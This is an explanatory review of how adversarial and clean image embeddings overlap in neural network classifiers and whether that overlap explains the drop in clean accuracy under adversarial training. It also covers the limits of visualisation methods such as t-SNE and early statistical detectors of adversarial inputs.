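# Overlap of adversarial and clean inputs in embedding space, and its effect on clean accuracy

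## What overlap in embedding space means

Neural networks process an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer computes for an input is that input's embedding at that layer, also called its "representation" or "feature vector". A list of 512 numbers defines a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers can measure how far apart two inputs are in that space. They have done this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. If adversarial examples lie in the same places as unaltered ("clean") inputs, that might explain why networks trained to resist such attacks usually make more mistakes on clean inputs than normally trained networks do.

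### Embeddings, attacks and adversarial training

Most measurements come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the final decision. Park, Kim and colleagues write a classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)) in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024). The feature extractor g is everything up to the penultimate layer, and h is a linear classifier that turns the embedding g(x) into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Since h can only divide the space with flat boundaries, g has to do nearly all of the sorting into classes. In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021), Steinberg and Munro trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The embedding in this case is the 512 numbers that the network's penultimate layer gives for each image.

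Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 8/255, a common choice for small images, no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack within that limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

> x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y)) )

The loss ℓ grows as the network gives the true label y a lower probability. Its gradient ∇ℓ shows which direction raises the loss for each pixel value. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, then clips any change larger than the budget. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Attacks like this can reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to 0%.

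Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With n training images xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the aim is to find network weights θ that solve

> min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) : x′ within ε of xᵢ }

The inner maximization is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. The label yᵢ never changes, so an attacked image of a truck is still labeled a truck.

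Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of clean test images that the network classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) reports 82.92% for the same architecture with PGD adversarial training. That network classifies 46.74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The ten-point gap in clean accuracy is approximate because the two figures come from different code, but it is not unusual. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a mean loss of 7.59 points compared with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

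### Three things that "overlap" can mean

An attacker can alter a photograph of a truck until a network classifies it as a bird. Researchers use "overlap" for at least three arrangements of such altered images and clean ones in embedding space, with very different consequences for accuracy.

In *same-class overlap*, the attacked truck lies among clean trucks. Defenders want this because a boundary that classifies the clean trucks correctly also classifies the attacked truck correctly. Su and colleagues found roughly this pattern in adversarially trained networks. Clean and attacked training images formed the same clusters, one per class, though the points were more widely scattered around each centre than in a normally trained network.

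In *wrong-class overlap*, an attacked image of one class lies among clean images of another, such as an attacked truck among clean birds. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) plotted this case in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, using 200 clean trucks, 200 clean birds and a set of attacked trucks that the network misclassified as birds. In the undefended network, the attacked trucks were in the centre of the bird cluster. After adversarial training, some had moved out, but most were still inside.

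*Class overlap* can occur without an attack, as when clean images of trucks and birds lie in the same region and the network confuses them. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a digit's nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer often belonged to another class, even after training on attacked digits.

A network can show more than one of these kinds of overlap at once. Adversarial training might move attacked trucks back among the clean trucks while the truck and bird clusters drift together. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) would then improve and clean accuracy would fall. Saying that "clean and adversarial embeddings overlap more" would be true of both changes but would not distinguish them.

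### The label-conflict argument

The usual case for blaming overlap for lost clean accuracy starts from the wrong-class kind. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) put it most clearly, in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, under the name "cross-over mixture". For trucks and birds it runs like this:

1. PGD alters clean trucks until their embeddings lie among clean birds.
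2. Adversarial training gives each of these images its original label, "truck".
3. The bird region now carries two labels.
4. To fit the attacked trucks, the boundary moves until the region falls on the truck side.
5. Clean birds that lie there come out as trucks, and clean accuracy drops.

Suppose a small region holds 100 clean birds and 120 attacked trucks, so close together that the classifier has to give them all the same label. Labelling them all "bird" produces 120 errors and labelling them all "truck" produces 100, so training favours "truck" and all 100 clean birds are misclassified. Real training minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, but the outcome is the same. The best prediction for the region is 54.5% truck and 45.5% bird, so the network outputs "truck". If the birds come from a class of 1,000, bird accuracy falls by ten points. For overall accuracy to fall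 by ten points, about the gap for the ResNet-18, the same would have to happen in all ten classes.

The argument fails if there are 80 attacked trucks instead of 120. "Bird" is then the better label, the clean birds are still classified correctly, and only robust accuracy falls. Overlap therefore lowers clean accuracy only if the attacked trucks outnumber the clean birds, or at least outweigh them in the loss. In plain min-max training, the batches contain only attacked versions of the birds, not the clean images. The clean birds still have some protection, because a clean image lies within its own attack budget, so the worst-case loss that training minimizes can never be smaller than the clean loss.

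Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) restate the idea in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, where they attribute "heavy cross-over" between clean and attacked images to needlessly large margins. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) presents a related, formal argument. An attack shifts an image's true label distribution, meaning the probabilities an ideal classifier would give each class, but the assigned label stays the same. This mismatch sets a lower limit on the label noise in the training set. This argument concerns the images themselves and does not require attacked trucks and clean birds to share a region of the embedding.

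Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the label conflict lowers clean accuracy. They changed the attack used in training so that PGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input, or a few steps later. Attacked trucks then end up just across the decision boundary instead of deep among the birds. With a large network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.34%, against 87.30% for standard adversarial training (a figure they took from earlier work). Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was about the same, at 46.13% against 45.80%. The label conflict could explain these results, but so could the weaker training attack that results from stopping early, since weaker attacks tend to reduce clean accuracy less whatever the mechanism. The similar accuracy under attack is some evidence against this second explanation.

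In a second experiment, described in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) gave the attacked images of each class their own label, so the network learned "truck" and "attacked truck" as separate classes. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.01%, close to the best that normal training achieves. This result is harder to reconcile with the argument than it first appears, because if attacked trucks and clean birds really occupied the same spot, "attacked truck" would conflict with "bird" exactly as "truck" did. The result suggests that the network could already tell attacked trucks from clean birds, and that the difficulty was in drawing one boundary around both clean and attacked trucks. Levi and Kontorovich attribute the high accuracy to simpler boundaries. Wang and colleagues describe a related and widely held explanation, that adversarial training produces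 complicated boundaries that generalise poorly to new images.

### The gap: training also moves the embedding

Adversarial training updates the embedding g as well as h, but the discussion so far has held g fixed and moved only the boundary. A network can lower its loss by misclassifying the 100 birds, or by changing g until the attacked trucks no longer overlap with them. The change to g might shift the clusters, tighten them, or alter how many units respond to an input (activation sparsity). Wrong-class overlap at the start of training may therefore be gone by the end.

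Sometimes the groups do not overlap, at least on the training images. Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks for 400 epochs (passes through the data) and note that robust networks can reach 100% training accuracy on attacked images. In such a network, no attacked training truck remains on the bird side, and no training bird is misclassified as a result. If clean test accuracy is still low, the cause must be how the network treats images it has never seen. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a network that separates the groups late in training by memorising training images together with their attacked versions. In that experiment, accuracy on attacked test images had peaked at epoch 108 of 200, so the later fitting did not help with new images.

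Separation does not always succeed, even on the training data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) measured clean accuracy for networks trained with increasingly large attack budgets, which limited the total size of the change rather than the change per pixel. Accuracy on the clean *training* images fell from 99.98% with no attack to 97.23% at a budget of 0.25 and 86.03% at 1.0, the largest budget. Test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and then 81.62%. Label conflict would produce this pattern, but the paper offers another explanation, that robust training does not memorise mislabelled images. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the position of the embeddings after training matters.

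### Distance counts only relative to spread

A network can still distinguish birds from trucks even if the measured distance between their clusters in embedding space has shrunk.

Suppose two equally common classes, birds and trucks, lie on a line and are normally distributed around +m and −m, each with standard deviation s. The best boundary between them is at zero. A bird is classified as a truck when it falls below zero, which is m/s standard deviations below the birds' centre. The error rate for birds is therefore Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and by symmetry it is the same for trucks.

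| m | s | m/s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |

Halving the distance between class centres while the spread stays the same raises the error almost sevenfold, but halving both leaves the error unchanged. Similarly, one could halve every number in a network's penultimate layer and double the weights of its final layer without changing any prediction. A raw distance between clusters is therefore meaningless without the width of the clusters. The error can also rise when the class centres stay where they were but the spread grows. Su and colleagues saw wider scatter after adversarial training, which is a reason to check for this.

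The example carries over to many dimensions. Wang and colleagues use a standard theoretical model in which the two classes have means +θ and −θ and the same spread σ in every direction. Along the line through the two means, this model is the same as the example above, with m equal to the length of θ and s equal to σ.

Park and colleagues make a similar point without using bell curves. They call a dataset r-separated if points of different classes are at least 2r apart (2r is their "separation factor"), and R-clustered if points of the same class are at most 2R apart. When r is larger than R, every point is closer to all points of its own class than to any point of another class, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point makes no errors. Separation alone doesn't guarantee this, because a new truck may lie far from the known trucks and have a bird as its nearest neighbour.

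### Why a t-SNE plot is weak evidence

Much of the evidence for overlap is visual, including the truck-and-bird picture from Mao and colleagues. They made it with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that close neighbours stay close. It converts the distances from each point into neighbour probabilities, then searches for a layout that reproduces them. Long distances have very little effect on the layout.

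*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that clearly separate clusters in a t-SNE plot can come from either strongly or barely separated data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels out. Adding a huge constant to the squared distances in well-separated data therefore makes all points almost equally far from one another without changing the plot.

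t-SNE can also hide real separation, and this error matters more for claims of overlap. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) collects datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show, whatever the settings. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE places distant outliers in the nearest group of points, because it has to give every point some neighbours. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the two directions of greatest variation, kept most of them separate. Attacked truck images that are far from every bird image, but whose nearest neighbours are birds, could likewise appear in the middle of the bird cluster.

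Steinberg and Munro show that the apparent overlap between attacked and clean images depends heavily on how the embeddings are projected. They attacked their CIFAR-10 network, projected the 512-number embeddings to two dimensions in several ways, and checked whether the clean point nearest to each attacked image belonged to the class that the network had predicted for that image. For a simple one-step attack, it did in 86% of cases with t-SNE and 29% with PCA. For a stronger, repeated attack, the figures were 99% and 41%. The embeddings were the same for both projections, yet only the t-SNE plot would suggest nearly total overlap with the wrong class.

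PCA is not a safe replacement, though it fails more predictably. A flat projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. A PCA plot can therefore show that points are separate but not that they overlap, because points that lie together may differ in any of the 510 directions the plot leaves out. This weakens the MNIST finding on class overlap, which rests on neighbours in a two-dimensional PCA projection. It also weakens Zhang and colleagues' illustration of their cross-over mixture, a PCA plot of the seventh layer of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. That plot is also limited because the points that mix are attacked images from the two classes, with no clean images among them.

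Papers still infer geometry from plots. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) plots clean and attacked digits using M-PHATE, a different projection method. The attacked clusters shift further from the clean ones as the attack budget grows. A trend over several budgets is better evidence than a single plot, but these plots don't establish how large the shift is in the full embedding.

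Numbers computed in the full embedding avoid the projection, but they too can look like heavy overlap when a classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly. Mao and colleagues took the attacked images that had fooled the network and divided their average distance from the clean images of the wrong class by the average distance among those clean images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.053 at a budget of 8/255, so attacked trucks were hardly further from the birds than the birds were from each other. In the two-class example with m = 2 and s = 1, if both classes have the same spread in all 512 dimensions, the average squared distance is 1,024 within a class and 1,040 between classes. The ratio of typical distances is then only about 1.008, yet a flat boundary still classifies 97.7% of the points correctly. The comparison is rough, because real embeddings do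 not spread evenly in all directions and Mao and colleagues measured angles.

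## Adversarial images that land among clean images of another class

PGD alters an image to raise the network's loss on the true label, without aiming for a particular embedding. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) targeted the embedding directly. They altered photographs slightly until each one's embedding nearly coincided with that of an unrelated photograph from another class, and called the results "feature adversaries". The networks had no adversarial training, so they also provide a direct test of whether such close overlap with the wrong class is enough to lower clean accuracy.

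### Matching the embedding of a guide image

The attack needs a source image, say a truck, and a guide image, say a bird. With φ(I) for the embedding of an image I at a chosen layer, the attack looks for the image that solves

> minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖² over I, with every pixel value of I within δ of the source

This objective contains no class label. The limit δ restricts the size of the perturbation, as ε does in PGD. Sabour and colleagues mostly set δ to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which left negligible visible distortion and no visible trace of the guide.

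They worked mainly with CaffeNet, a network closely related to AlexNet that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its penultimate layer, FC7, represents each image as 4,096 numbers. They attacked more than 20,000 source-guide pairs at that layer, but these used only 20 source images, with guides from all 1,000 classes.

The predicted labels changed along with the embeddings. In 100 random source-guide pairs, CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class 95 times and never to the source's. Five other networks assigned it to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

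The attack often failed at FC7 in a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles. With some small images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues also had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. This second problem matters because much of the research on overlap uses these two datasets.

### How close the embeddings get

The simplest measure is the distance from the adversarial embedding to the guide divided by the distance from the source to the guide. This ratio is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the attack got no closer to the guide. The average ratio at FC7 was 0.32 with δ = 5, 0.12 with δ = 10 and 0.05 with δ = 25. If the attack had only pushed the truck's embedding into an empty part of the space, the ratio would have stayed near 1 or risen above it.

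Even with a low ratio, an adversarial image can lie outside the guide's class. If the bird embeddings form a tight enough cluster, a point that has covered 88% of the way from the truck could still be outside it. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared the adversarial embedding's distances from its guide and its source with distances within those images' classes. The adversarial embedding was typically much closer to its guide than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours. Only 8% of the adversarial images were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

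They also found the three training images nearest to the adversarial image and the three nearest to its guide, excluding the guide itself, and counted how many appeared in both lists. If the adversarial image were an outlier far off to one side, its neighbours would differ from the guide's.

A third measure, the rank, shows how crowded a point's surroundings are. It is the percentile of the point's average distance to its three nearest neighbours, compared with the same average for all images of the class. An isolated point has distant neighbours, so its rank would differ sharply from its guide's. Each row of the table covers 100 pairs with δ = 10.

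| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median rank difference (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | 5.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% | 1.2 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% | 1.3 |

The medians hide some misses. In the worst CaffeNet pair, the ranks of the adversarial image and its guide were almost 65 points apart.

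### Whether they would pass for natural embeddings

An adversarial image's embedding could be close to a bird's and still be distinguishable from a natural bird embedding by the classifier's later layers or by a statistical test. It might lie slightly off the surface that natural embeddings lie on. Sabour and colleagues used two more measures to check for this.

One measure is a local log-likelihood. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and centred it on the guide. The distribution was wide in the few directions in which those neighbours vary most and equally narrow in all the others. They then computed the log-likelihood of the adversarial embedding under this distribution and, for comparison, those of the other five neighbours and the guide's 41st to 50th nearest neighbours. The adversarial embeddings did not score far below these natural neighbours,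 as outliers would, whether the guide was a training or a validation image.

The other measure, angular consistency, does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. It compares the directions from the guide to each of the 15 reference neighbours with the directions from the adversarial embedding to the same neighbours, and averages the cosines of the angles between them. The average is 1 if the two points coincide. It drops if the adversarial embedding is a distant outlier, because all 15 neighbours then lie in roughly the same direction from it. The adversarial embeddings again scored like natural ones.

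How much do these tests rule out? Suppose the guide's neighbours are all about a distance r away, and the adversarial embedding sits at distance t from the guide, in a direction at right angles to every direction in which the birds differ. By Pythagoras, each neighbour is now √(r² + t²) away. The order of the neighbours doesn't change, so the neighbour count would show perfect agreement however large t is. The other two measures do change:

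| t/r | Increase in distance to neighbours | Angular consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.894 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.707 |
| 2 | 124% | 0.447 |

A small sideways displacement would be much harder to detect than a distant outlier. The log-likelihood is also insensitive to such displacements, because its distribution peaks at the guide, so any point close enough to the guide scores well, and because 15 neighbours can reveal at most 14 directions of variation out of 4,096. The measurements therefore establish that the adversarial embeddings lie very close to a natural embedding of the wrong class, but they don't rule out a small, systematic offset of the kind detectors look for.

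### Ordinary attacks often stop at the edge

Feature adversaries are a special case, because an ordinary attack only has to change the label and need not move the embedding as far. Sabour and colleagues compared feature adversaries with images from an older attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The embeddings of the older attack's images were not close to their nearest neighbours, and a bell-shaped distribution around the nearest neighbour described them poorly.

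Adversarial images from the label attack also shared more active units with their source images than feature adversaries did. Of the FC7 units active for at least one of the two images, 39% were active for both under the label attack, compared with 12% for feature adversaries. At the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%.

Sabour and colleagues present this as a difference in kind, but part of it may be a difference in how far each attack goes, since the label attack stops at the smallest change that works while the feature attack can use its whole budget to get closer to the guide. A later comparison of four attacks by Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, fits this reading. They trained two small networks on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, then followed attacked images through the layers.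 For trucks misclassified as birds, for example, they would find the nearest training images from those two classes only and record what share were trucks.

In the early layers the attacked images mostly had neighbours from their true class. What happened later depended on the attack:

- PGD flipped the neighbourhood. In the CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks, almost all neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers. In the other MNIST network, which was convolutional, the flip came only at the end.
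- Two attacks that minimise the total size of the change often left the image with more neighbours from its true class than from the wrong one, even near the last hidden layer. The network misclassified these images anyway.
- An attack that changes as few pixels as possible ended up with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class.

So an attack can fool a network without producing much wrong-class overlap. Pócoš and colleagues found that the embeddings of noise patterns were even more clearly separated from those of the test images, although the networks classified the patterns as some object or digit with at least 95% confidence. They also report that the activations of attacked images are "entangled" with those of clean test images, but their measurement ignores class, so attacked trucks could lie among clean trucks or among clean birds.

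*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) measured the movement on a much larger scale, using 500,000 attacked images, ten for each ImageNet validation image. Each attack targeted a class that three networks, considered together, had rated very unlikely. The paper reports two ratios at the last convolutional layer. The first is the attacked image's average distance from its original class divided by the average distance within that class. It was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18, so the attacked images were further out than a typical member, though only barely in AlexNet. The second is the attacked image's average distance from the target class divided by the average distance between the two classes. It was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76, respectively.

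These numbers show that the adversarial images move towards the target class, but not that they reach it. A clean image of the target class would also normally score below 1 on the second ratio. Averages over a whole class are also much coarser than Sabour and colleagues' comparison with a single guide image.

### Why the collisions are easy to make

In practice, a bound on pixel changes does little to prevent such large moves in embedding space. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attacked normally trained ResNet-50 networks without a bound. They started from one image and changed its pixels to minimise the distance between its embedding and that of another image. The result still tended to look almost exactly like the starting image. They conclude that distance in a standard embedding does not match what people perceive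 as similarity.

CaffeNet reduces 154,587 input numbers to 4,096 at FC7, so a great many images must share nearly the same embedding. That alone does not explain why one of them should lie within a few steps of almost any photograph. Part of the explanation comes from *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, in which Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and other inputs in one space. They estimated that its embedding changes about a hundred times as fast along the directions their matching attack used as along random directions. A network can therefore be insensitive to random noise and still be very sensitive to changes in a few directions, which an attacker can find.

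Steepness at the starting point was not enough for CaffeNet. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the attack never got the distance ratio below 0.8. The search has to follow the network's curves. (In ImageBind, Salman and colleagues saw the embedding change roughly in a straight line on the way to a match, so this may depend on the network.)

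As a control, Sabour and colleagues also attacked CaffeNet with random weights. When the weight matrices were orthonormal, the average FC7 ratio was 0.34 at δ = 5 and 0.12 at δ = 10, practically the same as in the trained network. With plain random weights, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.26, so the attack was weaker but still moved the embeddings a long way. Because a random network has learned nothing about trucks or birds, its collisions can't come from a badly learned boundary between them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture is at least partly responsible.

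### Repeats on newer encoders

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, ran the same kind of attack on medical vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease, the embeddings of the altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target's embedding and 0.34 to the original image's. On a second collection of retinal images, the averages were 0.77 and 0.37.

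On the graded photographs, the network gave the altered image the target's true label in 74% to 76% of cases. This is close to the roughly 81% that perfect copies of the targets' embeddings would reach, since the network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. In the second collection, the rate was 73% to 74%, further below the clean accuracy of 87.2%. Raising the pixel limit fivefold made almost no difference in either collection.

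The paper's results on blood-cell and skin images are harder to interpret. For skin images, it reports 51.5% accuracy on the original labels after the attack and a 73.5% match with the target labels. These add up to 125%, which would be impossible if every pair had two different labels, as in the retinal experiments, so some pairs probably shared a label.

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) studies encoders that handle several kinds of input. It shows that the embeddings of thermal images of people and of background are separate when the images are clean but overlap under attack. The evidence for the overlap is a t-SNE plot, which is weak by itself.

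CLIP, an encoder trained to give images and their captions similar embeddings, is a more informative case because researchers have tested whether another model also assigns the adversarial images to the target class. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) pushed images towards the text embedding of a chosen class in six encoders, using 300 image-target pairs for each encoder and budget. They then classified the altered images with a separately trained ResNet-50. At a budget of 16/255, images altered using plain CLIP reached a similarity of 0.48 to the target, but the target was among the ResNet's top five predictions for only 1% of them. With TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, the similarity was lower, at 0.28, but the target was in the top five for 12% of images. At the much larger budget of 64/255, the top-five rates were 1.3% for plain CLIP and 29%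 for TeCoA.

A stronger attack on plain CLIP raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63 at the largest budget without giving the ResNet any more evidence of the target. The pattern did not hold for SigLIP, another encoder without adversarial training, which had both low similarity and a low recovery rate. The target was a piece of text, and CLIP's text embeddings lie apart from its image embeddings, so higher similarity does not directly measure overlap with clean images of the class.

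Even so, the result agrees with a 2016 observation by Sabour and colleagues. On average, 54% of the feature adversaries they made for one network also fooled another, but the second network did not consistently assign the guide's class. An adversarial truck image placed among bird images in one network's embedding is usually somewhere else in another's.

### Overlap without a loss of clean accuracy

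These attacks don't affect clean accuracy because they change neither the network's weights nor the clean test images. Pócoš and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.2% of clean images correctly, even though PGD could produce images whose neighbours in embedding space came from the wrong class. The retinal network's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and about 5% on altered ones.

Overlap alone can't explain lower clean accuracy. An attacker can put 120 adversarial truck images among 100 clean bird images in embedding space, but almost by definition, this doesn't change the network's predictions for the birds unless the network is trained to label that region "truck". Attackers can create such overlap almost at will in undefended networks, which also have the best clean accuracy.

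Adversarially trained networks supply a comparison in the other direction. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their three networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an extra term that drew each attacked embedding towards its clean original. The distance from the target class rose towards 1, meaning less wrong-class overlap, while clean accuracy fell:

| Network | Distance ratio to target class, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
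|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.80 | 0.90 | 54.53% | 49.89% |
| VGG-16 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 68.20% | 62.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 66.38% | 64.24% |

Dong and colleagues measured the fine-tuned networks' distances on attacked images they had made for the original networks. Images built to fool one set of weights may well move less in the embedding space of another. A new one-step attack with a budget of 5/255 still cut the fine-tuned networks' accuracy to between 4% and 10%, so new attacks might have restored much of the overlap.

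Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the robust network itself. They could not get close to the target's embedding with small changes to the source image. They needed changes much larger than those used in the network's training, and when they set no limit, the result came to resemble the target image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a similar contrast in newer encoders. Matching an embedding in plain CLIP produces uninterpretable images, while doing so in robust versions recovers the subject, its colours and even small text. It is hard to make unrelated images share an embedding in such robust networks, although adversarial training usually lowers their clean accuracy.

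None of this refutes the label-conflict argument, which is about what happens during training. If training moved the attacked truck images out of the region occupied by clean birds, and the network lost accuracy on clean birds in the process, it would end up with little overlap and lower clean accuracy, as these networks do.

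## Detecting adversarial inputs from their embeddings

Sabour and colleagues' tests could not rule out a small, systematic offset between feature adversaries and clean embeddings, and detectors test for such offsets. A detector computes a score from an input's embedding and flags the input as adversarial if the score passes a threshold. If the detector flags nearly all attacked images and almost no clean ones, the two groups can't occupy the same region of embedding space.

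The detector's error rates put a number on this. Let p and q be the distributions of clean and attacked embeddings, and measure their overlap as the shared area ∫ min(p, q), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never meet. For any detector,

> overlap ≤ false-positive rate + miss rate

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of attacked inputs it lets through. The area shared by the clean and attacked distributions is at most the false-positive rate inside the flagged region and at most the miss rate outside it, so the total overlap can't exceed the sum of the two rates. If a detector flags 2% of clean images and misses 3% of attacked ones, the overlap is at most 5%. A detector that fails proves much less about the overlap, because a better score might have separated the inputs.

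### Density and dimension around a point

Early detectors measured how crowded the clean embeddings are around an input. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used a kernel density. If the network assigns input x to class t, the score is

> K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t

where φ is the embedding at the last hidden layer. When the network calls an attacked truck a bird, each training bird adds nearly 1 to the score if it is close by and nearly 0 if it is several σ away. A low score means that few known birds support the prediction.

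Density can miss an attacked image that has the usual number of neighbours at the usual distance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance instead. Doubling the radius doubles the count if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest clean embeddings, the estimate is

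> LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives it a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7. If the point moves a distance t at right angles to the surface containing its neighbours, its distances to them become more nearly equal and the LID rises, to 2.9 for t = 2 and 5.9 for t = 4. For t = 0.5 it is only 1.8, so LID would also have trouble detecting a small offset.

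Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives Ma and colleagues' AUC scores for a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random unattacked one (here a clean image or a copy with random noise). Guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.9% | 82.4% |
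| Repeated steps, stopping when the label changes | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Repeated steps, continuing past that point | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Few pixels changed | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| Smallest total change | 91.4% | 98.9% |

The easiest attack to detect was the one that continued past the decision boundary. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 98.8% of the images from this attack had a lower density than their originals, each measured against its predicted class. Pócoš and colleagues found that a similar attack, PGD, surrounds an image with neighbours from the wrong class, but those neighbours can still be far away. Perhaps the continuing attack moves a truck image past the clean bird images, to a region where the nearest clean images are still birds but none are close.

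### Testing a whole batch

Two-sample tests ask whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as a set of clean ones. The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a kernel k that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones,

> MMD² = average k within the clean set + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between them

Suppose eight embeddings lie at positions 0 to 7 on a line, four of them are clean, and the kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/4). A permutation test computes MMD² for all 70 ways of dividing the eight points into two labelled groups of four, to check whether a given value is unusually large.

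| Clean | Attacked | Within clean | Within attacked | Between | MMD² | Divisions with an MMD² at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 6, 7 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 10 of 70 (14.3%) |

At the usual 5% level, the test detects the shifted batch but not the spread-out one, although no attacked point lies among the clean points in either batch. Comparing variances would detect the spread-out batch, because the variance is 1.25 for the clean points and 9.25 for the attacked ones, and no other division of the eight points gives such a large difference.

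*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to raw inputs, not embeddings. Batches of 50 attacked inputs were usually enough for reliable detection. Later work reported that the test missed adversarial data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributed this failure partly to the simple Gaussian kernel, and showed that the test could distinguish adversarial from clean data when it used a kernel based on a deep network and tuned for test power.

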